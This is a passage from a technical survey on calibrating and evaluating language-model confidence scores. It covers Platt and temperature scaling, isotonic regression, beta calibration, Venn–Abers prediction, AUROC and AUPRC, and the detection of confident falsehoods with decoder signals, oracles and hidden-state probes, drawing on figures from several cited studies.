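Minimizing the log loss can produce a negative slope $b$, which reverses the ranking, so one should check the sign after every fit. The correct sign depends on how the software writes the formula. Lin, Lin and Weng use $1/(1 + e^{Ac + B})$, where a rising curve has a negative $A$. If the slope has the wrong sign, Kull and colleagues suggest setting it to zero and fitting again. Every answer then gets roughly the overall accuracy as its probability, which is reasonable when the score has not been shown to be useful.

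Calibration error can fall even when the fitted slope has the wrong sign. Ma and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as a score. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, the fitted slope was −0.30 and the intercept 6.02. If the input is the log-odds, a value of 5 becomes 0.99 and a value of 10 becomes 0.95, so the estimated probability falls as the model's confidence rises. The expected calibration error still fell from 0.058 to 0.032. The model got about 6% of the test questions wrong. At that rate, the 700 calibration questions would contain about 40 errors, which is not many for estimating a slope.

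### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, drops the intercept. For a single confidence score between 0 and 1, it is

$$q(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad T > 0.$$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling on the log-odds with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards one half, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. For example, $T = 2$ turns 0.9 into 0.75. The slope cannot be negative, and $T$ is the only number to fit. Unlike the sampling temperature, $T$ doesn't change the answer, only the probability reported for it.

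Without an intercept, the map can never move a score from one side of one half to the other. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that temperature scaling therefore cannot calibrate a model whose confidences all exceed one half while its accuracy is below one half:

1. If $c > 1/2$, its log-odds are positive, and dividing them by a positive $T$ keeps them positive.
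2. Every scaled confidence therefore exceeds one half, and so does their average.
3. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins. This average is at least as large as the gap between overall average confidence and overall accuracy.
4. The ECE is therefore greater than one half minus the accuracy, whatever the temperature.

Shen tested eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. They also stated their confidence as a whole number, which Shen divided by 100. For every model on each dataset, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, even for models that did no better than guessing.

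Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so the proof implies that its ECE stays above 0.276 under temperature scaling. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060. An intercept alone would have removed most of the error, since setting $a = -1.24$ and the slope to zero gives every answer a probability of 0.224.

In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached 100, the upper limit of the search. By the paper's own figures, the remaining error was within one percentage point of the bound in five of these cases and 1.5 to 3 points above it in the other three, although Shen writes that it was within one point in all eight. The search limit may explain some of the excess, because at $T = 100$ a confidence of 0.99 still becomes 0.511.

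Temperature can also be applied to the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, but this is a different operation. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 and 100 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. At $T = 2$, the first token's probability falls to 0.23. The result depends on how the other tokens split the remaining probability, so two answers with the same original score can end up with different probabilities, and the ranking of answers can change.

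Ma and colleagues appear to use this version. They call it "Platt scaling", but they describe applying temperature scaling to the token-based scores and the two-parameter version only to the models' judgements of their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of the GSMHard problems, and the average probability of its answer tokens was about 0.97. If nearly all of these scores exceeded one half, applying a temperature to the scores themselves would have left an ECE of at least about 0.15. The reported ECEs are lower, at 0.091 for the arithmetic mean and 0.045 for the geometric mean.

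### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. Among all values that never fall as the score rises, it finds those with the smallest total squared distance from the labels. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes them as follows:

1. Sort the answers by rising confidence, treating answers with equal scores as one block with their average label.
2. Add the blocks one at a time. If a new block has a lower value than the one before it, merge the two and give the result the average label of all its answers.
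3. Compare the merged block with the one before it, and keep merging until no value is lower than its predecessor.

The table runs the algorithm on the eight answers from the Platt example.

| Next label | Step | Fitted values so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New block | 0 |
| 0 | New block | 0, 0 |
| 1 | New block | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | Merges with the 1 before it | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | New block | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
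| 1 | New block | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| 0 | Merges with the 1 before it to give 1/2, then with the earlier 1 to give 2/3 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 1 | New block | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 |

Only the order of the scores matters, so log-odds, probabilities and surprisals all give the same fitted values. This is an advantage over Platt scaling, where the result depends on the scale. When a new answer's score lies between two calibration scores, the Python library scikit-learn interpolates linearly, according to Kull and colleagues.

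Each fitted value is the share of true answers in its block, so the map is perfectly calibrated on the answers used to fit it, however few they are. In the example, the value of 1 rests on a single answer, to which Platt scaling gives 0.72. Vovk and colleagues point out that isotonic regression will have an infinite log loss on a large enough test set, because some true answer will score below all the calibration answers and get a probability of 0. One of their reviewers suggested adding two artificial calibration answers, a false one with an infinitely high score and a true one with an infinitely low score.

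Isotonic regression also merges scores by assigning the same probability to answers that had different scores. The eight answers started with eight confidence levels, but only four remain. A system that answers only above some threshold can now answer only one, four, six or all eight of these questions. Using the original score to break ties avoids this loss.

### Beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction

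Kull and colleagues proposed beta calibration for scores between 0 and 1. It replaces the single slope on the log-odds with two:

$$q(c) = \sigma\big(a + b_1 \ln c - b_2 \ln(1 - c)\big), \qquad b_1, b_2 \ge 0$$

When $b_1 = b_2$, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. Separate slopes let the two ends of the curve have different shapes. When $c$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, $-\ln(1-c)$ rises from 4.6 to 6.9 while $\ln c$ changes by less than 0.01, so the curve's shape near 1 depends almost entirely on $b_2$. Separate slopes can therefore help with averages of token probabilities, which are often close to 1. Any logistic regression program can fit the map with $\ln c$ and $-\ln(1-c)$ as inputs, but one has to check that both slopes are non-negative.

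On 41 datasets with seven kinds of classifier, Kull and colleagues found no method significantly better than beta calibration on log loss or Brier score. Beta calibration was significantly better than logistic calibration for four of the seven classifiers. They applied the logistic curve to scores between 0 and 1, so part of the advantage may come from the log-odds scale rather than the extra slope.

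Venn–Abers prediction makes isotonic regression more cautious. For each new answer, it fits the regression twice, once with the answer added to the calibration set as false and once as true. The two fitted values for the new answer are $p_0$ and $p_1$. Vovk and colleagues, who made the method fast enough for large datasets, combine them into one probability:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

Suppose a ninth answer has a higher score than the other eight. If it is labelled false, it merges with the four answers just below it, and $p_0$ is 3/5. If it is labelled true, $p_1$ is 1. The combined probability is 1/1.4, or 0.71, whereas plain isotonic regression would return 1. For an answer that scores below the other eight, $p_0$ is 0 and $p_1$ is 1/3, so the result is 0.25 instead of 0. With more calibration answers, one additional label matters less, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ get closer.

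Vovk and colleagues prove that the value belonging to the correct label is perfectly calibrated if the new answer and the calibration answers are independent draws from the same distribution. The correct label is not known in advance, however, and the guarantee does not extend to the probability obtained by combining the two values. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) describe the two values as an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability, which is a stronger claim than Vovk and colleagues prove.

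Manokhin and Grønhaug compared these methods on 21 classifiers for tabular data, none of them a language model. Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by an average of 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Platt scaling helped in only about half the cases, and calibration often made the strongest classifiers worse. Setting aside a calibration set left less data for training these classifiers, which could explain some of the harm. Calibrating an already trained language model doesn't reduce its training data, but labels used to fit the map are not available for learning an aggregation rule.

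### Results on language models

The table shows the ECE averaged over Shen's 22 model-dataset combinations. Each map used 200 calibration questions, and the test sets contained 1,271 questions for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA.

| Map | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.343 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.122 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.055 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.051 |

Isotonic regression had the lower error in 12 combinations and Platt scaling in seven, with three ties. The paper's figures include an exception to Shen's claim that both maps improved calibration in every combination. Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 0.023, which Platt scaling raised to 0.033 and isotonic regression to 0.028.

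The two methods differed more in how many distinct confidence levels they preserved. Platt scaling kept every level in all 22 combinations, while isotonic regression reduced the average number from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. Shen therefore chose Platt scaling for experiments on when a model should defer to a person.

All 22 Platt slopes were positive on the calibration questions, but on the test questions the AUROC was below 0.5 in five combinations, so answers with higher confidence tended to be correct slightly less often. A positive slope from 200 answers is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful. Where the AUROC is near 0.5, nearly all of the improvement in ECE must come from moving the average confidence to the average accuracy.

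These were confidences that the models stated in words, not decoder signals. The properties of the maps do not depend on the source of the score, so the limit on temperature scaling applies to any single score between 0 and 1, and any strictly rising map preserves the score's ranking. The number of levels does depend on the source, because models mostly state a few round numbers, whereas an average of token probabilities differs for almost every answer. Isotonic regression would therefore merge many more levels when fitted to that average.

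Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression to calibrate decoder signals for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, fitting it to 919 labelled answers and testing it on 400 others.

| Score | ECE before fitting | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.622 | 0.064 |
| Answer tokens, geometric mean | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Whole response, arithmetic mean | 0.457 | 0.055 |
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.320 | 0.060 |

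After fitting, the four scores had nearly equal errors, and the differences are small compared with the sampling error (the 95% interval for the first row is 0.036 to 0.110). If labelled answers are available, it therefore makes more sense to choose the aggregation rule that ranks answers best than the one with the lowest calibration error before fitting, because a monotone map can correct the scale of a score but not a bad ranking.

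Even after fitting, the probabilities may be only slightly better than assigning every answer the same probability. For the answer-token mean on GSMHard, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.606 to 0.219, but assigning every answer a probability of 35%, the model's accuracy, would have scored 0.228.

Fitting can worsen calibration when a score is already well calibrated. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of the model's judgement of its own answers from 0.055 to 0.076. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, it raised the ECE of the whole-response geometric mean from 0.025 to 0.035. Both changes are within sampling error, but they give no reason to expect fitting to help when the ECE is already this small.

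### Choosing a map by sample size

Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled answers already reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error substantially. This does not show that 50 answers are enough to learn the shape of a curve, because the average confidence on GSMHard was so far from the accuracy that almost any correction would have helped. Ignoring the scores and assigning every answer a probability equal to the accuracy on 50 labelled answers would typically miss the overall accuracy by about 0.05.

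The number of errors in the calibration set matters as well as the size of the set. Ma and colleagues observed that calibration needed fewer examples on GSMHard than on the easier datasets. In a random sample of 50 answers, a model that is 35% accurate gives about 32 false ones, but a model that is 96% accurate gives only two, too few to show which scores go with errors. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the wrong answers. This saves labels only if one can guess in advance which questions are hard, and it gives the calibration set a larger share of wrong answers than the system will produce in use. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects for that larger share.

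The number of answers needed also depends on the map. Isotonic regression estimates each level from the answers in one block. If 200 answers form five blocks of 40 and the true share of truthful answers in a block is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Platt scaling uses all 200 answers to estimate two numbers, so it is less sensitive to noise, but its curve can have the wrong shape. Kull and colleagues found that isotonic regression tended to compare better with other methods on larger datasets, in line with earlier research.

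The table gives reasonable starting points, though the boundaries are rough.

| Labelled answers | Map to try first |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50, or fewer than about 10 true or 10 false | Overall accuracy for every answer, or an intercept on the log-odds with the slope fixed at 1 |
| 50 to a few hundred | Platt scaling on the log-odds with smoothed targets |
| A few hundred to 1,000 | Platt scaling, compared with beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction |
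| More than 1,000 | Venn–Abers prediction or isotonic regression, with the original score to break ties |

Temperature scaling is worth considering only when the scores lie on both sides of one half, or when the average confidence is already close to the accuracy. With enough labels, one can compare several maps by cross-validation within the calibration set, using log loss or the Brier score. ECE is a poor criterion because even a constant map can have a very low ECE. Fitting the chosen map separately for each model and type of question is safest, since fitted maps often transfer poorly.

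## Discrimination: ranking true answers above false ones

Discrimination is how well a score separates true answers from false ones. It depends only on how the score ranks the answers, and it determines how many false answers a system can catch without rejecting many true ones.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

Suppose a system accepts every answer whose confidence score reaches a threshold and flags the rest. A stricter threshold lets through fewer false answers, but also fewer true ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of true answers accepted against the share of false answers accepted at every threshold.

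The eight answers from the Platt and isotonic examples have scores from 1 to 8 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time traces their curve:

| Lowest accepted score | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
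| 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The curve moves up when the next answer is true and to the right when it is false. AUROC is the area under this curve. Each false answer adds a column one quarter wide, as high as the share of true answers that score above it. The heights are 1/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.75. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

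Counting pairs gives the same number. Four true and four false answers form 16 true-false pairs. The true answer with score 3 outranks two false answers, those with scores 5 and 6 outrank three each, and the one with score 8 outranks all four. The true answer therefore ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, or 0.75.

When two scores are equal, the pair counts half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{true}} > c_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{true}} = c_{\text{false}})$$

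Definitions of AUROC differ in how they count ties. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) counts a tie as a full win, so a score that is the same for every answer would have an AUROC of 1, rather than the 0.5 it would have if a tie counted as half a win.

### Strictly monotone maps leave AUROC unchanged

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing map, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope.

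1. For any true answer $i$ and false answer $j$, $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, and $g(c_i) = g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i = c_j$.
2. Each pair therefore earns the same credit (1, ½ or 0) before and after the map.
3. AUROC is the average credit over all pairs, so it does not change.

The whole ROC curve stays the same, because accepting answers with $c \ge t$ is the same as accepting those with $g(c) \ge g(t)$.

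A strictly decreasing map reverses the order of every pair, so it would turn an AUROC of 0.75 into 0.25. This happens when a Platt fit has a negative slope. Rounding can also change AUROC by creating ties. In standard double-precision arithmetic, any log-odds value above about 40 becomes a probability of exactly 1. Computing AUROC from the original scores avoids the problem.

### Ties from isotonic regression

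Isotonic regression can give different scores the same value, so the proof does not cover it. For the eight answers, the fitted values are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. Before the fit, the true answer with score 3 ranked below the false one with score 4, and the true answers with scores 5 and 6 ranked below the false one with score 7. These three pairs now tie and count for half a point each, which raises the total from 12 to 13.5 and AUROC to 13.5/16, or 0.84.

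On the fitting data, such a change can only be upward. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that the ROC curve of the fitted values is the convex hull of the original curve, the shape of a string stretched tightly over it. The new points on the hull correspond to accepting some of the tied answers at random. If the system accepts the answer with score 8 and tosses a coin for each of the three answers tied at 2/3, it accepts on average half of the true answers and one eighth of the false ones.

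A higher AUROC on the calibration set after isotonic regression is not evidence of better ranking, because the algorithm uses the labels to merge scores only where their order is wrong. For example, if the score is uninformative and the calibration set has one true and one false answer, the true answer scores higher half the time, giving an AUROC of 1. The other half of the time, isotonic regression merges the two scores and raises the AUROC from 0 to 0.5. The average AUROC after fitting is therefore 0.75, but on new answers it is still 0.5.

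Merging usually makes the ranking slightly worse on new data. If the original score would rank the true answer above the false one in 60% of the pairs inside a block, merging turns all the pairs into ties, which count as only 50%. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) reports that Venn–Abers prediction, which builds on isotonic regression, lowered the held-out AUROC of three popular classifiers by 0.6% to 0.7% on average across 30 tasks with tabular data. Setting aside data for calibration may explain part of this drop. For one of the classifiers, XGBoost, Venn–Abers prediction also reduced a measure of miscalibration by 86%, so it was worthwhile if the aim was accurate probabilities.

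### Better probabilities without better ranking

By the proof above, safe mass would have the illustrative AUROC of 0.91 before any fitting, although Alpay and Alakkad write that a logistic calibration "yields" it. The map $\sigma(a + b\pi)$ would keep this AUROC for every $a$ and every positive $b$. With the invented values $a = -6$ and $b = 8$ used earlier, an average safe mass of 0.62 became a probability of 0.26. With $a = 0$ and $b = 8$, it would become 0.99. Both maps have the same AUROC but cannot both be well calibrated, so we cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.91 whether the probabilities are correct.

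Xu and colleagues measured the two properties separately, starting from the fixed TRACE formula.

| Version | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, uncalibrated | 0.182 | 0.163 | 0.772 |
| TRACE, calibrated | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.772 |
| TRACE's three terms with learned weights | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.778 |
| TRACE+ | 0.137 | 0.054 | 0.792 |

Calibrating the single score lowered the Brier score by 0.028 but did not change AUROC. Learned weights, which can change the order of two answers, raised AUROC slightly. Most of the AUROC increase came with the richer features of TRACE+. Calibration alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement in Brier score, so a lower Brier score does not by itself show that a method discriminates better.

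In one content moderation study, better discrimination came with worse calibration. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, trained a model to identify risky accounts on a social platform. When at least 95% of flags had to be correct, their model caught 71.3% of risky accounts, compared with 56.2% for a baseline without the added training on the platform's policies. However, its confidence was less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.176 against 0.128). Platt scaling then reduced the errors to 0.029 and 0.038, respectively, without changing the share of risky accounts either model caught.

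Wu and colleagues found that adding up the first-token probabilities of all the possible labels in each class changed the ranking of the accounts and lowered the Brier score from 0.214 to 0.131. Unlike a monotone map of the original score, the sum can reorder the accounts because it uses probabilities that the original score leaves out.

If a score ranks answers as well as possible, it needs only calibration to give accurate probabilities. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* proves that isotonic regression then recovers the true probability for each case. In practice this requires plenty of data, and decoder signals rank answers far less well than the best possible score.

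### What one AUROC hides

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a system uses only one at a time. To translate AUROC into a catch rate, one needs an assumption about the scores. Suppose the risk scores of true and false answers are normal with the same variance, and that their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *HalluTracer*,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

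where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. An AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to $d = 1.90$.

A threshold that flags 10% of true answers lies 1.28 standard deviations above their mean score and 0.61 standard deviations below the mean score of false answers, so it flags $\Phi(0.61)$, or about 73%, of the false answers.

As with alarms on reasoning steps, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common false answers are. The table shows 1,000 answers at two error rates. The higher rate, 28%, is that of the ordinary decoder in Alpay and Alakkad's illustration.

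| | 28% of answers false | 5% of answers false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers caught | 205 of 280 | 37 of 50 |
| True answers flagged | 72 of 720 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 28% |

The AUROC is 0.91 in both columns. If a better model makes fewer errors and the detector ranks that model's answers equally well, most flags will be false alarms.

Two scores with the same AUROC can also behave very differently. For example, a score might rank 82% of false answers below every true answer, but separate the other 18% from true answers no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.82 + 0.18/2, which is again 0.91.

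| Share of true answers flagged | False answers caught, normal scores | False answers caught, score with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 82% |
| 10% | 73% | 84% |
| 40% | 95% | 89% |

The score with a blind spot is much better when avoiding false alarms is a high priority, but a stricter threshold never removes its remaining errors. If 28% of all answers are false, about 6.5% of the accepted ones will still be false after the system removes the detectable errors, no matter how few answers it accepts. With the normal scores, a strict enough threshold can bring this share as close to zero as desired.

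In Xu and colleagues' data, windowed entropy and the meaning-weighted score MARS both had an AUROC of 0.778 for errors in a single number, name or claim, but they caught different shares of those errors at the same false-alarm rate. At a rate of 10%, windowed entropy caught 38% and MARS caught 49%. At 20%, windowed entropy was slightly ahead, with 66% against 64%. For an application with a particular false-alarm rate, comparing scores at that rate is more informative than comparing their AUROCs.

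Pooling tasks can raise AUROC even if the score is useless within each task. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another of the same size. A map fitted separately to each task then gives every answer a probability of 0.9 on the first task and 0.1 on the second. A random true answer outranks a random false one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the map only distinguishes the easier task from the harder one.

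TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.877 when Xu and colleagues pooled their four tasks, but averaged 0.792 within tasks. Differences in accuracy between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. For a system that handles only one kind of question, the within-task average is the better guide.

### Precision–recall curves

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the system flags. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall.

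From riskiest to safest, the eight answers are false, false, true, false, true, true, false and true. After each false answer, the precision so far is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7. These values average 0.83, which is the AUPRC. If the task is instead to find true answers, the ranking starts from the safest answer and the values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.77. AUROC is 0.75 either way. A reported AUPRC is ambiguous unless the paper states which class is positive. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation in image analysis, recommends treating the rarer class as positive.

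Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the base rate. A random score has an AUPRC about equal to the share of false answers. If each true answer among the eight appeared ten times, AUROC would stay at 0.75 but AUPRC would fall from 0.83 to 0.59. *Metrics reloaded* gives an example with a rare positive class in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is 0.32.

This dependence makes AUPRC misleading for comparing models with different error rates. On TruthfulQA, HalluTracer, a method based on hidden states, had a higher AUPRC for Llama-3.1-8B than for Qwen2.5-32B (0.73 against 0.51), but a lower AUROC (0.71 against 0.81). A rival method that ranked answers almost at random had AUPRCs of 0.43 for the Llama model and 0.18 for the Qwen model, which suggests that the Llama model made more than twice as many errors and that this raised HalluTracer's AUPRC.

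*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang et al., 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally superior to AUROC when one class is rare, although many researchers prefer it in that case. The paper also proves that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where the positive class is more common. If false answers are the positive class, AUPRC could therefore favour improvements on obscure topics, where models make many errors, over equal improvements on familiar ones.

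The two measures agree when one score's curve is better everywhere. When the curves cross, AUPRC favours the score that does better at low false-alarm rates, according to *Resolving power* (2023). AUPRC is therefore useful for choosing between scores on the same answers when false answers are rare and a person can check only the riskiest few. However, it is imprecise in small samples, especially those with few positive cases. If the number of answers people can check is already fixed, reporting precision and recall at that number is simpler.

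### Confident falsehoods

Decoder signals measure how uncertain the model was about what to write. They fail when a model writes a falsehood with high confidence, as it may do with a popular misconception. Such an answer gets the same score as many true ones, and a calibration map gives every answer with that score the same probability. If 90% of the answers with the highest confidence are true, the false ones among them also get a probability of 0.9.

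Xu and colleagues compared three types of error with correct answers of similar length from the same task. The last column shows the share of errors TRACE+ would catch at a 10% false-alarm rate, calculated from its AUROC and again assuming normally distributed scores.

| Type of error | Number of errors | Best other score, AUROC | TRACE+, AUROC | Implied catch rate of TRACE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
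| Number or arithmetic | 92 | 0.879 | 0.927 | 78% |
| Name or text span | 438 | 0.801 | 0.836 | 54% |
| Factual claim | 65 | 0.589 | 0.607 | 18% |

Decoder-level signals detect arithmetic errors much better than factual ones. A model that miscalculates often splits probability among several digits, but a model that repeats a common myth may assign high probability to each token. Total log-likelihood had an AUROC of just 0.528 for factual claims. With only 65 factual errors, the standard error of these AUROCs is about 0.04, so TRACE+'s lead over the next-best score could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that factual errors with little instability during decoding call for other methods, such as retrieval or an external check.

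Sampling more answers does not reliably rank true answers above false ones, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It is zero if all samples have the same meaning. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many questions had semantic entropy near zero, and the model answered some of them correctly and others falsely. A threshold on semantic entropy cannot separate correct from false answers that have the same value.

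The consequences were most visible for strict targets. Phillips and colleagues wanted Ministral-8B to decline enough biomedical questions that at most 15% of its remaining answers would be wrong. No threshold on the entropy-based scores achieved this without rejecting nearly all questions. One of these scores, mean surprisal, is computed from a single answer. This resembles the score with a blind spot, whose error rate stops falling however strict the threshold.

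Models sometimes give a false answer even when they assign the correct one substantial probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted name for the correct answer. In one example, where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131. Their total of 0.490 exceeded the 0.312 for "Mos", which began the wrong answer, but the model wrote "Mos" because the correct answer's probability was split between spellings.

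Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the correct answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. Such failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest instruction-tuned models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that larger models more often err despite having learned the answer.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token matched a correct answer, and the error came later. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" may have reflected Levine all along, as Yeom and colleagues partly concede. The clearest evidence that the model could have answered correctly comes from cases like "Mos", where the first token was already wrong, but these made up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

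These cases are also not the most confident falsehoods, because at least 0.2 of the probability lay on the correct answer and the wrong token could have at most 0.8. A signal such as first-token entropy may therefore detect the conflict. The later errors can be harder to detect. In instruction-tuned models with at least 70 billion parameters, when the first two tokens of a wrong answer both matched the correct answer, the entropy at the second token was only 0.05 to 0.10.

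Decoder signals become less useful for detecting wrong answers as instruction-tuned models get larger. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at all sizes. Instruction tuning seems to make large models assign higher probability to their first token, whether it is right or wrong. Even the total probability on the correct answer's first tokens, which can't be computed without knowing the answer, became less informative, with its AUROC falling from 0.935 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.816 for the 70-billion one.

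### Oracles, retrieval and hidden states

An oracle can catch a false answer that the model rates as highly probable, because the oracle's judgment of an answer does not depend on the model's confidence. If a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.97, the surprisal is only 0.03, which is too low to suggest an error. But if the oracle bars that year, the safe mass is at most 0.03, which is a clear warning.

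The benefit is limited to what the knowledge base covers. Suppose an oracle catches half of the falsehoods in the earlier blind spot and never blocks a true answer. AUROC then rises from 0.91 to 0.955, and the lowest achievable error rate among accepted answers drops from 6.5% to 3.4%.

Using the oracle during decoding also changes which errors are left to rank. Truth-Aware Decoding never outputs a token the oracle bars, so its remaining false answers contain only tokens the oracle allowed, and many of them will have a high safe mass. An AUROC measured on an ordinary decoder's answers could therefore overstate how well safe mass ranks the guarded decoder's answers, even though the guarded decoder makes fewer errors.

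Retrieval can fill gaps in the knowledge base, but Truth-Aware Decoding retrieves documents only when the safe mass is low or no token is allowed. If the oracle bars only contradictions, a confident falsehood about a person missing from the knowledge base has a safe mass of 1, so the decoder retrieves nothing. A trigger based on surprisal or entropy would also miss the falsehood, because the model is confident in it. To find these errors, a system has to retrieve documents regardless of confidence, at least for claims where mistakes are serious.

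Hidden states may contain information about truth that the next-token probabilities do not show. Phillips and colleagues used labelled answers to train a probe that predicts, from the model's hidden states for the question, whether the answer will be correct. The table compares the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA with that of semantic entropy.

| Model | Probe | Semantic entropy | Advantage of the probe |
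|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | +0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | −0.071 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | −0.073 |

Neither the probe nor entropy is better for all models, but the correlation between their risk scores was only 0.34 to 0.54, which suggests that they detect partly different errors. For Qwen3-4B, the probe gave different scores to questions that tied at zero entropy, and it often rated the false answers among them as riskier. Combining the two usually improved the ranking and let the system meet stricter error targets. The main exception was a difficult set of medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its targets. The combination may look slightly better than it is, because Phillips and colleagues fitted its weights on the same answers they used to fit the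 probe.

HalluTracer reads the hidden states just before the answer begins. It trains a probe at every layer and averages their outputs with equal weights, which worked about as well as learned weights. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.81 over six models. TRACE+ reached 0.654 on the same questions, but the results are hard to compare because the labels differ greatly. Xu and colleagues counted about 89% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers as wrong, whereas the AUPRCs that Guo and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B suggest an error rate below a third.

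HalluTracer did much better when the text to judge was already in the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 on a set of true and false statements. Recognizing a false statement is evidently easier than predicting an error before the model makes it. A score computed before the answer is the same for every answer sampled for a question, so it can show that the question is risky but cannot pick out the true answer.

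Probes do not always outperform decoder signals. In Xu and colleagues' comparison over four tasks, a hidden-state probe had an average AUROC of 0.766, slightly below the 0.772 of the label-free TRACE formula. On reasoning tasks, Song and colleagues found that using clusters of hidden states raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 over standard baselines on GSM8K and most sets of MATH-500 problems, but lowered it by 0.03 on AIME 2025. Probes also require labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models rarely grant. When both are available, a probe is most worth using where the model is often confidently wrong, because token probabilities are least informative there.

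## Whether the probabilities are right, and when to abstain

When a system uses the probabilities to make decisions, such as whether to answer, their values matter, not just their order.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts test answers into bins by estimated probability and plots each bin's accuracy against its average estimate. Well-calibrated bins lie near the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the estimates were too high, and a point above it means that they were too low. This invented example has 100 answers in three bins:

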